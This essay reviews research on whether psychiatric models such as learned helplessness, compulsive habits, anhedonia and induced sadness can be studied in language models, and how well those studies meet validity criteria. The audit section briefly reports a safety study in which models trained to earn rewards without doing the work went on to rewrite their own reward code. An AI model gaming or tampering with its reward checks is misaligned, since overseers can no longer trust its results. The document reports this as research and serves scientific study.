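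Researchers usually rule out general damage by comparing the effects of disabling a chosen target and a random one. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience to find units in 18 models that respond selectively to language. Disabling those units severely impaired the models on language tasks, whereas disabling random units did not. An anhedonia experiment needs the same control to show that the location of the damage matters.

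### Representing a symptom and having it

A study can find the same kind of internal pattern without making any claim about the model's own condition. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure patients' symptoms from their own words, because a single questionnaire total hides how much symptoms differ between patients. One group of 3,703 patients who met the same criteria for depression had 1,030 different combinations of symptoms.

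The researchers had Gemma-3-27B read 51 short descriptions of symptoms from six clinical sources. They averaged its internal activity for three groups of symptoms: mood, bodily symptoms such as poor sleep and fatigue, and suicidality. The result was a *direction* for each group, a pattern that can be more or less present in the model's activity. They then tested the directions on 423 other passages from William Styron's memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and Reddit posts. Another language model had first rewritten all the texts in the third person so that differences in style would not affect the results.

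For each direction, the passages that clinicians had assigned to that group had the highest typical score. However, the scores are only useful for ranking passages on one symptom at a time. For example, passages about mood typically scored −0.08 on the mood direction and 0.85 on the suicidality direction. A separate direction for depression as a whole scored a depressive passage higher than a description of a happy moment about 79% of the time. One of the highest-scoring happy passages was about a sore throat that had cleared up.

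Zhu and colleagues' directions would be useful for assessing patients because they track how the text describes someone else. Zhu and colleagues don't suggest that Gemma itself was depressed while it read. The distinction is especially clear for bodily symptoms. Gemma has an internal pattern for waking too early and being unable to fall asleep again, although it has never slept. A psychiatrist who reads a patient's file also represents insomnia in some form without experiencing it.

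Finding a depression pattern inside a model, even a very accurate one, does not show that the model is depressed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues went further than Zhu and colleagues by adding their patterns to a model, which changed its decisions. But an intervention can show that a representation influences behavior without showing that it represents the model's own condition. A novelist's idea of a character's despair, for example, affects what the novelist writes even if the novelist is not in despair.

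This difficulty hardly arises for some disorders, such as aphasia, a loss of language ability that usually follows brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues set some of a model's weights to zero and scored its output on a clinical test for aphasia. While a model that writes "I feel worthless" has only produced a sentence about a symptom, a model that can no longer produce a grammatical sentence has a language impairment, whatever caused it and however unlike a patient's it may be.

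Researchers have to find out what an emotion representation does when no text describes the emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its preferences and other behavior, so they are more than a record of the text it has processed. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a positive or negative state can affect a later choice when the visible text is identical.

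They first had a model write about its experience in two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. They then had it process the finished text again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant pattern to its activity during the passages about one zone. Finally, they stopped adding the pattern and asked which zone the model would like to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, and only the model's cache differed. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

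In five of seven open models, a more pleasant pattern reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone. The researchers kept the steering weak enough for the models to write coherently, and patterns in random directions had much smaller effects, centered near zero. Extrapolation can't explain this difference. The state would still disappear when the conversation ends, because the cache is discarded then.

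It is doubtful that this was the model's own feeling, because the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zones. The steering also changed the model's predictions about what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model had stored the pleasantness as a property of the place, not as a memory of how it had felt there.

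Berg and Kaiser describe some contrary evidence from Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), who found that 25 open models have a pain-related direction that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to harm aimed at the user. The direction at least distinguishes the model from other people, but it might still represent the pain of the assistant as a character in the conversation.

Berg and Kaiser also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control its own steering. They told it they had made an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what it did. The model regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger. It removed steering in random directions significantly less often. A property of some imaginary place can't explain this. But OLMo had just seen what it wrote under the adjustment, so it may have been reacting to bad text rather than a bad state.

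## What would show that the process is the same as in people, and has any study shown it?

If a researcher has ruled out imitation, role-play and general damage, and a language model still behaves differently because of something that happened to it, the change is real but may have nothing to do with helplessness or compulsion in people. To use one of those names, the researcher needs construct validity, meaning that the same explanation must account for both the model's state and the human disorder. With animals, much of the evidence for this is biological. Researchers can compare a rat's prefrontal cortex, stress hormones and the many genes it shares with people to a patient's, but a language model has none of these.

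Schulz and Scheuber therefore keep only those of Belzung and Lemoine's criteria that make sense for a machine. They drop species, biological markers and response to drugs, which leaves three comparisons:

- The *cause* must carry the same information. A rat that cannot stop a shock and an agent that fails whatever it does both have evidence that their actions make no difference.
- The *computation* must be the same, meaning the steps that turn what the subject receives into what it does.
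- The *response to interventions* must be the same, for interventions that have a machine counterpart. Antidepressants have none. Exposure therapy does, because a machine can also meet a situation it has learned to avoid and find that nothing bad follows.

Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that they treat a failed task for a language model as equivalent to a shock for a rat. The comparison of causes depends on this assumption, which these criteria do not test. A shock matters to a rat before any experiment begins, but a failed task may matter to a language model only as a number in its training procedure.

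### Comparing computations

In *Computational validity*, Redish, Kepecs and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing species by how they process information. In their view, a finding carries over from rats to people if both use similar strategies and mechanisms, regardless of how similar the tasks look. They also warned that two individuals can solve the same task by different computations, so researchers should work out what each individual is doing. For example, the female rats in Baratta and colleagues' study turned the wheel as well as males did, but apparently out of habit.

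In a standard test of anxiety in rodents, the same behavior can have different causes. The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open arms that an animal can fall from. Anxious animals stay behind the walls. *Thinking computationally in translational psychiatry* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2024) simulates an animal that judges each move by weighing the best and worst outcomes that could follow. Suppose exploring an open arm is worth 10 if all goes well and −100 if the animal falls. An animal that gives the fall a weight of 5% values the arm at 4.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100) and goes in. At a weight of 20%, the value is −12 and the animal stays away. But an animal that has little drive to explore, or that hardly moves, would also stay behind the walls. An experimenter who only records where the animals go can't tell whether a new drug has changed the weight they give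 to falling, their drive to explore, or how much they move.

Yamamori and Robinson point out that, conversely, the same computation may produce behavior in another species that looks nothing like the human symptom. A pessimistic chatbot can't avoid the open arms of a maze, as an anxious rodent does, but it might ask for permission before every step of a task, and a researcher looking for the symptoms of anxiety could easily miss this.

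Almost any two systems perform the same computation if it is described loosely enough. For example, a thermostat and a person in a hot room both detect heat and act to reduce it. The description therefore has to be precise enough that a study could show it doesn't fit both systems.

### Naming a theory and its rivals

Schulz and Scheuber's correspondence criterion adds this precision. A researcher must name an *account*, a theory of a human psychiatric process precise enough to predict results that rival theories do not. The researcher must also name its rivals and choose interventions for which the theories predict different results. The machine's state corresponds to the account if the results match the account's predictions and not those of the rivals. They took the idea from the experiment that silenced the prefrontal cortex of rats. For decades before that experiment, both theories of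 helplessness had predicted the same behavior.

Theories can disagree about what causes a state, what internal mechanism underlies it, when it should appear and what should reverse it. To test a claim about the cause, researchers need to compare the AI model with a copy that has gone through the same history without the one feature proposed as the cause, not just with an untreated copy. In Schulz's second experiment, for example, only the link between answers and rewards differed.

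Under this criterion, a result that fits the account does not count in its favor if other language models can forecast it from text alone, because a model imitating the literature would produce it too. A result that contradicts the account counts against it whether or not models can forecast it. This is a sensible precaution, but textbooks describe the best-known theories so thoroughly that models could forecast most of their behavioral predictions. For those theories, only interventions inside the model being studied can provide supporting evidence.

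Even a perfect match would show only that a certain computation is enough to produce the human behavior in that machine, under those conditions. It would reveal nothing about serotonin or genes, and researchers would still need evidence from patients that people work the same way. If a machine faithfully carries out the computation that a theory describes but the symptom doesn't appear, the theory is missing something.

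### The case of compulsive behavior

Compulsive behavior is repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences, as when someone washes their hands until the skin is raw. Schulz and Scheuber use it as a worked example because it has two competing explanations. One is a *goal-directed deficit*, in which people fail to connect their actions with outcomes well enough to stop when an outcome loses its value. The other is *excess habit*, in which a cue triggers the action regardless of what the person knows about its outcome.

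Researchers test for habits with *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food worthless, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less. After very long training, rats often keep pressing, which researchers interpret as a habit.

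Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, describe a devaluation test for people. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) learned which responses earned points. When some outcomes were no longer worth points, the patients responded for them more often than healthy volunteers did. Weak goal-directed control and strong habits can both make a person fail such a test, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, so this result alone doesn't favor either explanation.

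Other findings from patients are divided between a goal-directed deficit and excess habit. The patients in that experiment also knew less about which response led to which outcome, which suggests a goal-directed deficit. A gambling task suggests the same, because patients compared the possible outcomes of their choices less than volunteers did, even though nothing was repeated often enough to become a habit. But when patients learned to avoid electric shocks, they adjusted normally after a little practice and failed to adjust only after a lot, as excess habit predicts. And *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes patients who did not change their behavior even though they knew their actions had less effect than before, which poor knowledge can't explain.

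De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people by giving them extra practice. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. De Wit and colleagues conclude that patients who fail such tests probably have weak control, since habits seem hard to induce. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports no more success with a test in which responding prevented the reward.

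Participants in these experiments may have formed habits that didn't show. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, heavily practiced participants favored their old responses when they answered within about a second, but hardly at all when they took about three. People with time to think can apparently override a habit. If so, someone with weak control would show habits even if those habits were no stronger than usual, and the two explanations would describe parts of one process. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* treats them this way rather than as rivals.

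In a machine, Schulz and Scheuber propose to separate the explanations as follows. Researchers reward an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They test whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome. They then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and watch what it does without feedback. Finally, they silence the pathway inside the agent that links cues directly to responses and repeat the test. The two explanations make opposite predictions about an agent that keeps responding for the worthless outcome:

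| | Goal-directed deficit | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent keep responding? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Yes |
| Does it stop once the cue-to-response pathway is silent? | No | Yes |

Silencing distinguishes between them because it removes the habit and leaves everything else in place. An agent that knew all along that the response was pointless can now act on that knowledge, but removing the habit can't supply the knowledge if the agent never had it. Researchers have done something similar in rats. Gillan and Robbins report that even after long training, rats with a disrupted dorsolateral striatum, a region needed for habits, stop working for a worthless outcome.

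The silencing test also avoids the problem of imitation. A language model is trained on text saying that long practice creates habits, so it might produce the behavior in the first two rows of the excess-habit column without having a habit. But the agent receives the same text before and after the silencing, so imitation of that text can't explain a change in its behavior.

Nobody has run this experiment, and it would be difficult. Researchers would have to find separate components for goals and habits, but the components of today's models can rarely be separated so cleanly. They would also need to confirm that the outcome had become worthless to the agent. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this goes wrong. Earlier teams had let volunteers eat one snack until they were full and found that most kept working for it, apparently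 out of habit. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues made the devalued outcome cost money instead, most volunteers stopped, and those who continued had more often misunderstood the instructions. A chatbot that ignores a sentence about worthless points might also look compulsive because it misunderstood.

The two explanations may also both be partly true. An agent with weak knowledge and ordinary habits might improve somewhat after the silencing, a result that appears in neither column. Researchers could add this combination as a third explanation, but they would have to work out its predictions before running the test, or it would fit almost any result.

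### Twin models with and without control

Schulz's work with twin copies, published in November 2026, comes close to this kind of design. It is relevant to both the original theory of learned helplessness, in which subjects learn that they lack control, and the revised theory, in which they learn that they have it.

In the first experiment, the copy with control received a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after any other answers. Its twin received the same rewards regardless of its own answers. Either copy lost a fifth of a reward when it answered B first, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. Most copies without control came to avoid this loss. Across eight pairs, the copies without control answered A both times in 2,369 of 4,096 rounds, compared with 23 for the copies with control. Dogs without control similarly press their panels less.

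Both copies then learned a new version of the game. On average, the copies with control improved by 4.0 points more than their twins, where 100 points is one full reward. They improved more even on some answers they had initially been less likely to give. By the 16th training step the twins were equally good, so control affected how fast they learned but not how well they finally performed. The advantage appeared again with eight separately trained starting models (3.0 points) and with a model about three times as large (3.9 points).

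Copies with control improved by 3.8 points more than the reference copies, which had learned nothing from rewards. Copies without control improved by 0.6 points more, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result is evidence against the original theory as an explanation of how these copies behave, because the theory predicts that a lack of control does harm. But the test was mild. The copies without control could still avoid the penalty for answering B, and a longer series of uncontrollable rewards might have harmed them.

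The result less clearly supports the revised theory. The copies received no shocks and had no passivity for control to suppress, so under that theory control should not have put them ahead of the reference copies. Dogs given control did only as well as dogs that had never been shocked. Schulz concludes that the copies show a second effect of control, which comes from learning by reward, and that researchers don't yet know whether animals show it too.

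A more ordinary explanation is that training in one consistent direction makes a model learn faster later. When every reward follows the same answers, each training step makes those answers more likely. When rewards arrive at random, the steps partly cancel out. Schulz trained further copies directly on the answers that the copies with control had given, so these new copies had no rewards to control. They still gained 3.4 points over the reference copies, nearly 90% of the benefit.

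In the second experiment, with prewritten answers, the copy whose rewards followed its answers still learned faster in all 16 pairs. On a new task with three answers in a row, its probability of being right rose by 8.7 percentage points more than its twin's. Differences in what the copies practiced can't explain this result, but differences in consistency could, because the first copy's rewards always favored one sequence while its twin's favored random ones. Schulz leaves this question open. Neither experiment tested the extrapolation explanation, because neither included a told copy.

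### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber rated 43 published studies on their three criteria. Of these, 25 were about emotion or mental illness in language models, 11 came from AI safety, and 7 were mostly about agents that learn by trial and error.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: the history changed the machine | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
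| Alternatives: only a process shared with people explains the change | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence: the process fits one account and not its rivals | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

(The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study.)

Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy, but many met the cause criterion only in part because they recorded only a questionnaire score or some text. In 13 studies, the data favored an alternative explanation, usually because a description or an instruction was enough to reproduce at least part of the change. Nine studies produced a change that imitation of text can't explain, either because the agent was never given any text or because every condition had the same input. No study matched any of those nine changes to a theory of a human process.

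Only three studies, including Schulz's twin experiment, compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals. In *Theory-Driven Analysis of Natural Language Processing Measures of Thought Disorder*, Fradkin, Nour and Dolan (2023) altered the language model GPT-2 to simulate different theories of disorganized speech in psychosis. According to Schulz and Scheuber, the results matched neither of two theories on its own.

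The remaining study used an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024) weakened the connections in the agent's network to imitate the loss of connections between neurons in depression. The agent showed signs of anhedonia, became more avoidant and gave less weight to future rewards. Chalmers and colleagues also simulated theories that attribute depression to faulty reward processing, but they compared the theories by how many symptoms each produced, without first deriving what each predicted. This is closer to a test of face validity, because counting symptoms measures resemblance.

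Apart from Schulz's, only one experiment on language models resembled the work on helpless dogs by producing a state purely through the consequences of a model's own actions. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that let them earn rewards without doing the work, and the models occasionally went on to rewrite a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. The study was about safety and did not test a theory of a human disorder. A 2026 study of trial-and-error agents used the term "learned helplessness" for agents that stopped acting when trapped among punishing outcomes. But it compared them with agents of other designs, so the design rather than the trap may have caused the difference.

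The audit has weaknesses too. Claude Opus 5.5 rated every study using rules that Schulz and Scheuber wrote, and GPT-6 Astra rated them again without seeing the first ratings. The two models put 41 of the 43 studies in the same class, though they agreed less on the alternatives criterion. Their agreement shows that the rules are clear, but two language models could misread a paper in the same way, and no human has checked the ratings. The search relied mainly on psychiatric terms, which researchers in AI safety and machine learning seldom use, so it probably missed relevant work in those fields. Schulz and Scheuber also had a conflict of interest because they included their own study in the audit, although it did not rate well.

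The zero for the alternatives criterion is a weaker criticism than it looks. Schulz and Scheuber introduced the forecast test and the told copy in the same article as the audit, so earlier researchers could hardly have used them. The safety studies also had no reason to ask whether a model works like a person. It is fairer to criticize how few studies compared rival theories, at least among those that claimed to model a human disorder, because psychologists have long known how to do this.

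### Is the standard stricter than the one for animals?

Researchers used learned helplessness as a model of depression for decades before anyone silenced a rat's prefrontal cortex. By Schulz and Scheuber's rules, the model would have failed the correspondence criterion throughout that time. Other animal models also have gaps. For example, separating a young animal from its mother does not reproduce the event that triggers an episode of depression in adulthood. A critic could fairly ask why a language model has to meet a criterion that most of these animal models were never tested against.

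*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes a looser standard. It argues that researchers can learn from comparing a damaged language model with people who have had a stroke, even without a complete theory of how either works. If disabling part of the model produces the same errors as damage to a certain brain region, that is evidence that the two perform related computations. This is reasonable, and it avoids the problem of imitation as long as the model receives the same input before and after the damage. But different faults can cause similar errors, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a test between rival theories.

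The same fault can look different in two organisms, so the paper goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that a component whose failures resemble no human deficit does not process language the way biological systems do.

The main argument for a stricter standard is that language models, unlike rats, are trained on descriptions of the symptoms and share no ancestors with people. Experiments on models therefore have to rule out imitation and show a similarity in process that common ancestry already gives some reason to expect in rats.

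The looser standard hasn't worked especially well in animal research either. Yamamori and Robinson point out that psychiatric drugs fail in late clinical trials more often than drugs for conditions outside the nervous system, often because they don't work. They blame this partly on animal tests that imitate symptoms, and want researchers to check whether existing tests involve the same computations as the human disorder. That would hold animal tests to a standard much like the correspondence criterion.

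Researchers who study whether language models have states like pleasure and pain must make a similar choice about how strict their criteria should be. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) finds some evidence that models meet undemanding criteria for such states. The evidence is much less clear for stricter criteria, such as whether the state motivates a model to seek more or less of something. Researchers who disagree about whether models have these states may therefore disagree only about which criteria to use.

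Schulz and Scheuber's standard is stricter than ordinary practice with animals. The extra strictness is justified for the alternatives criterion, but for the correspondence criterion the better remedy is to hold animal studies to the same standard. A lack of testing doesn't show that a shared process is absent. A language model might share a process with patients that researchers can't isolate because the model's components are too entangled to silence one at a time.

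The amount of evidence required should also depend on how the result will be used. If a partial match in a language model suggests a cheap and harmless experiment on human volunteers, little is lost if the match turns out to be wrong. A company that wants to skip an early trial of a new therapy because the therapy worked on a chatbot should have to meet the full standard.

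## What can response to treatment prove about a machine?

Amphetamine psychosis became a model of schizophrenia partly because phenothiazines, a family of antipsychotics, relieved both conditions. Resemblance alone was weak evidence because the psychosis also looked like psychotic mania and other acute psychoses, as Angrist, who worked on the volunteer experiments, recalls in *Burton Angrist's comment*. Snyder suggested in *Amphetamine Psychosis* (1973) that phenothiazines might work through the brain's dopamine systems in both cases. Gershon, another of the experimenters, describes in *Events and Memories* how he used haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, to reduce or end the psychosis his team had induced.

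This reasoning has a gap, because a drug that blocks dopamine should counteract amphetamine, which releases it, whatever the cause of schizophrenia. The same drugs also help patients who have taken no amphetamine, which is more informative, but even that doesn't prove that too much dopamine causes their illness. Aspirin can likewise lower a fever without curing the infection. *Magic Bullets for Mental Disorders* makes this criticism of the dopamine theory in general, because inferring what is wrong in schizophrenia from what the drugs do assumes that they act on the disease itself. Gershon also found that haloperidol worked faster and more strongly against the induced psychosis than it does in chronic schizophrenia. Perhaps patients have something else wrong as well, or a long illness is just harder to treat.

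Later evidence came from measuring dopamine directly. *On the relationship of first-episode psychosis to the amphetamine-sensitized state* compared 21 unmedicated patients with first-episode psychosis with 28 healthy volunteers. A dose of amphetamine released more dopamine in the patients than in the volunteers. After the volunteers took amphetamine repeatedly, their dopamine release increased and no longer differed from the patients'. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result supports a shared process in a way that response to treatment could not.

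The amphetamine model still covers only part of schizophrenia. According to *Psychosis*, a review of rodent research, many experiments fail to reproduce negative symptoms such as social withdrawal. *Amphetamine-induced psychosis* adds that researchers don't know whether the drug causes a psychosis of its own or triggers a primary psychotic disorder in vulnerable people. If it triggers a primary disorder, some people who became psychotic on amphetamine were early cases of that disorder rather than models of it.

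### What could replace a drug

Patients expect to feel better after taking medicine, which is why drug trials include a placebo, but the chemistry of a drug like haloperidol does not depend on that expectation. A language model can't take haloperidol, and the nearest substitute is usually a therapeutic text, such as a relaxation exercise. Unlike the drug, the text describes how a recovering patient behaves, so the extrapolation explanation applies to its effects.

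Schulz and Scheuber therefore argue that predictive validity is not enough by itself for a machine. They treat a response to treatment as only one piece of evidence about a shared process, and they apply the forecast test to it.

Researchers also need to test treatments that don't work in patients. Suppose they try ten interventions on a chatbot with a high anxiety score. Six of the ten help anxious patients and four do not, but the chatbot's score falls after all ten. Its *sensitivity*, the share of effective treatments that lower its score, is 6/6, or 100%. Its *specificity*, the share of ineffective treatments that do not lower its score, is 0/4, or zero. The chatbot's responses are useless for choosing a treatment, because an intervention that lowers its score has a 60% chance of helping patients, the same as one picked at random from the ten. If the researchers published only the results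 for the six effective treatments, the chatbot would seem to be a perfect model.

Suppose a second chatbot improves after five of the effective treatments and one of the ineffective ones. Its sensitivity is lower, at 83%, but its specificity is 75%. Five of the six treatments that improved its score help patients, compared with one of the four that didn't. This chatbot's responses are informative, although ten treatments are too few to be sure. A chatbot with a 50% chance of improving after each treatment would agree with the patients on at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time.

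Researchers have to choose the ineffective treatments carefully. Willner's conditions for predictive validity rule out both missing effective treatments and responding to ineffective ones. The rat gambling task seems to make both errors, since it misses naltrexone and responds to drugs that act on dopamine. For a language model, a vacuum-cleaner manual is too easy a test because nobody would expect it to relieve anxiety, and the model can infer that. It would be better to use therapies that sound helpful but failed in clinical trials, ideally trials whose results appeared after the model finished training. If the model then responded only to the therapies that work, it could not easily have learned the difference from text.

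### Mindfulness exercises for language models

Developing a talking therapy is slow, and animals are little help. *Could AI transform mental health research?* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) describes the practical and ethical obstacles that led Wekenborg and her colleagues to try language models instead. Their study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. EKFZ for Digital Health lists the seven induced states as anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress. The models rated their own states on scales like those used with people. Wekenborg told Nautilus that the effects were specific and that the sadness text, for example, made a model rate itself as sad but not as disgusted or angry. The larger models responded more strongly, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick tied for the strongest response.

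Next, the researchers gave the models the mindfulness instructions they use with people, including a breathing exercise and "Sit very calmly", and the ratings fell. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea credits the study with checking that a neutral condition lowered the ratings far less. He also notes that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels, and that five runs per condition are too few to support some of the more striking percentages.

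The study also had a model complete unfinished sentences, which is a better measure than a self-rating because it doesn't ask the model about itself. After the sadness text, the completions were more negative, a bias familiar from research on depression. According to Wekenborg, the mindfulness exercise removed this bias. But extrapolation could explain both changes. Aceituno Cea notes that the researchers measured the bias in only one model, and Wekenborg accepts that a model may recognize the study's design and give the expected result.

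Schulz and Scheuber point out that in the study's own data, the mindfulness text also lowered the ratings of models with no induced state, by more than half. This is the most damaging result for the idea that mindfulness relieved an induced state. A breathing exercise may also relax a person who wasn't upset, so a lower rating doesn't show that the exercise relieved anything. A larger fall in the "sad" models wouldn't show it either. If the text halved every rating, a model that started at 8 would fall by four points and one that started at 2 would fall by only one.

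The uneven recovery may be more useful. Researchers could check whether the seven states improve in the same order in people as in models, for instance whether mindfulness also relieves stress more completely than disgust in people. They would then have to check whether other language models can predict that order.

### The analogy with rodents

Wekenborg and her colleagues defend their method by comparing it to animal research. Researchers can learn about schizophrenia from a rodent model even though the rodent may have no delusions. A model can also be useful without reproducing a whole disorder, as amphetamine psychosis was. For studying psychotherapy, language models have an advantage over rodents because they can converse, and therapists diagnose and treat patients mainly through conversation. Researchers can also give the same language model the same therapy as often as they like, vary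 one sentence at a time, and try approaches that might be too risky for a patient who is already struggling.

This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects the method just because chatbots have no feelings. But the analogy also requires a process shared with patients. Wekenborg and her colleagues leave open whether their models have one, and say the models may be following expected narratives. The models' advantage in language is also a weakness, because they learned to talk about sadness from the same text that explains how sad people talk.

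### A pilot as a forecast

Wekenborg has given another argument for testing therapies on language models. She asked in Nautilus why a model with "all the knowledge of humanity" should not be able to predict how a depressed person will react to a treatment. Perhaps it can, but it would not need to share the patient's condition to do so.

Schulz and Scheuber recommend reading such pilots this way. A pilot's value as a forecast doesn't depend on whether the model is in a state like sadness. If other models can predict the model's response from the text, that response may still be a good forecast of patients' responses, but its predictability makes it useless as evidence about a process.

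If a pilot study on a model is meant to forecast how patients will respond to a therapy, researchers may not need to make the model "sad". They could describe the therapy to the model and ask how much depressed patients would improve. They should compare these forecasts with those from the simulated patient, and both with the predictions of experienced therapists. Inducing sadness is justified only if it makes the forecasts more accurate.

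Researchers have to check forecasts against results from people. As a precedent, Schulz and Scheuber cite *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), in which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues compared models' forecasts of survey experiments with the actual results. The results of therapy are probably harder to predict. A survey experiment can measure someone's answer minutes after they read a text, while a therapy trial follows people for weeks or months, during which some drop out and others improve for unrelated reasons.

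Wekenborg's group plans to begin by comparing how established therapies affect language models and people. This is a sensible start, but a model may have been trained on the published trials and be reproducing their results. A fairer check would use trials that are still under way. The researchers would record the model's forecasts before the results came out, and include every trial in a chosen period so that failed therapies count too. The model would have to predict the size of the benefit over the trial's control group, because a model that always predicts improvement would, like the first chatbot, have perfect sensitivity and no specificity.

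Researchers who use a model to forecast responses to therapy would also have to vary the wording of their prompts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) caution against replacing human participants with language models and use slight changes in wording to illustrate the problem. If rephrasing a therapy changes a model's forecast more than replacing it with a different therapy does, the forecast can't help anyone choose between the two therapies.

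Wekenborg imagines a future rule that a new therapy must work on language models before anyone tests it on people. Trials would expose therapies that passed this pilot but failed in patients, but nobody would discover that a rejected therapy would have helped patients, because it would never reach a trial. Regulators could estimate how often this happens only by sending some rejected therapies to trial anyway. The most original therapies might be wrongly rejected most often, because the models' training text contains the least about them. Schulz and Scheuber cite Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that using AI as a substitute for people can produce illusions of understanding, and they apply it to pilots that nobody checks against trials.

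Another of Wekenborg's proposals, using a language model to test mental health apps, needs much less evidence. Doctors in some countries can prescribe these apps, and it would be unethical to put real patients through every difficult conversation to see how an app responds. A language model could send the app thousands of troubling or unexpected messages instead. If the app gives a dangerous reply, the developers have found a fault, even if no patient would have written that exact message.

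### Calming Gemma

*Gemma Needs Help*, by Anna Soligo, Vladimir Mikulik and William Saunders, is about treating a model for its own sake and makes no claim about patients. The researchers tested nine models from 2025 on tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer. In a typical puzzle, they asked the model to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without getting 150 as an intermediate result, and falsely told it that a solution existed. Another language model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

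Google's Gemma and Gemini models stood out. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model worked on a puzzle for eight turns, more than 70% of its conversations reached a score of 5, compared with less than 1% for models from other families. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Some late replies were pages of apologies, and others deteriorated into capital letters and sad faces.

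The researchers then tested what caused the escalation. When they replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Okay" or "Continue", Gemma's scores stayed flat, so being stuck on a puzzle was not enough to cause it. When they kept the rejections but deleted Gemma's earlier replies, only about 14% of replies reached a score of 5 by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the full conversation. Much of the distress therefore built up because Gemma was continuing from its own earlier distressed replies. The rejections still had some effect without those replies, since the average score doubled from 1.7 to 3.4.

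The researchers compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after the second stage of training, which turns them into assistants, to find out which stage was responsible. Models without assistant training don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had every model continue the same partly written replies. The three models were broadly similar before the second stage, which made Qwen and OLMo calmer but Gemma more frustrated. From a neutral opening, the finished Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% before the second stage and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The researchers had no access to Google's training data, so they couldn't tell which part of it caused the increase.

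The first remedy resembled supportive therapy. The researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm and didn't take difficult puzzles personally, and they added encouragement to every rejection. This lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations. But 10.5% of replies still reached 5, a larger share than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families produced without reassurance.

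Training worked far better, reducing the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%. The researchers collected 280 pairs of replies to the same kinds of puzzle, one calm and one frustrated, and used *direct preference optimization*, a method that adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. All the training examples were number puzzles, but the improvement extended to ordinary questions. Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

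Training Gemma only on calm replies, without frustrated ones for contrast, did not work. One version of this training made it slightly more emotional, perhaps because it also made the replies much longer. The successful training made Gemma much less likely to enter a spiral of distress, but it still could not reliably get out of one. When the researchers started the trained model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

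The training might have taught Gemma to hide its frustration. The researchers checked this by measuring how strongly the model's middle layers, the intermediate steps in its computation, favored emotion words. After training, these layers favored negative words much less, even when the model processed the same frustrated text. Training only the later layers had little effect, whereas training a few middle layers worked nearly as well as training all of them. This is good evidence that the training changed more than the final choice of words. But the measure relies on emotion words, so it could miss a state that did not make those words more likely.

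### What a successful transfer would look like

The remedy did not require any clinical concept. The researchers needed a way to score frustrated language and a set of calm replies, and they could have used the same method to stop a model from overusing exclamation marks. They did use reassurance to obtain the calm replies, but reassuring someone takes little specialist knowledge, and they could probably have found enough calm replies without it by collecting more samples.

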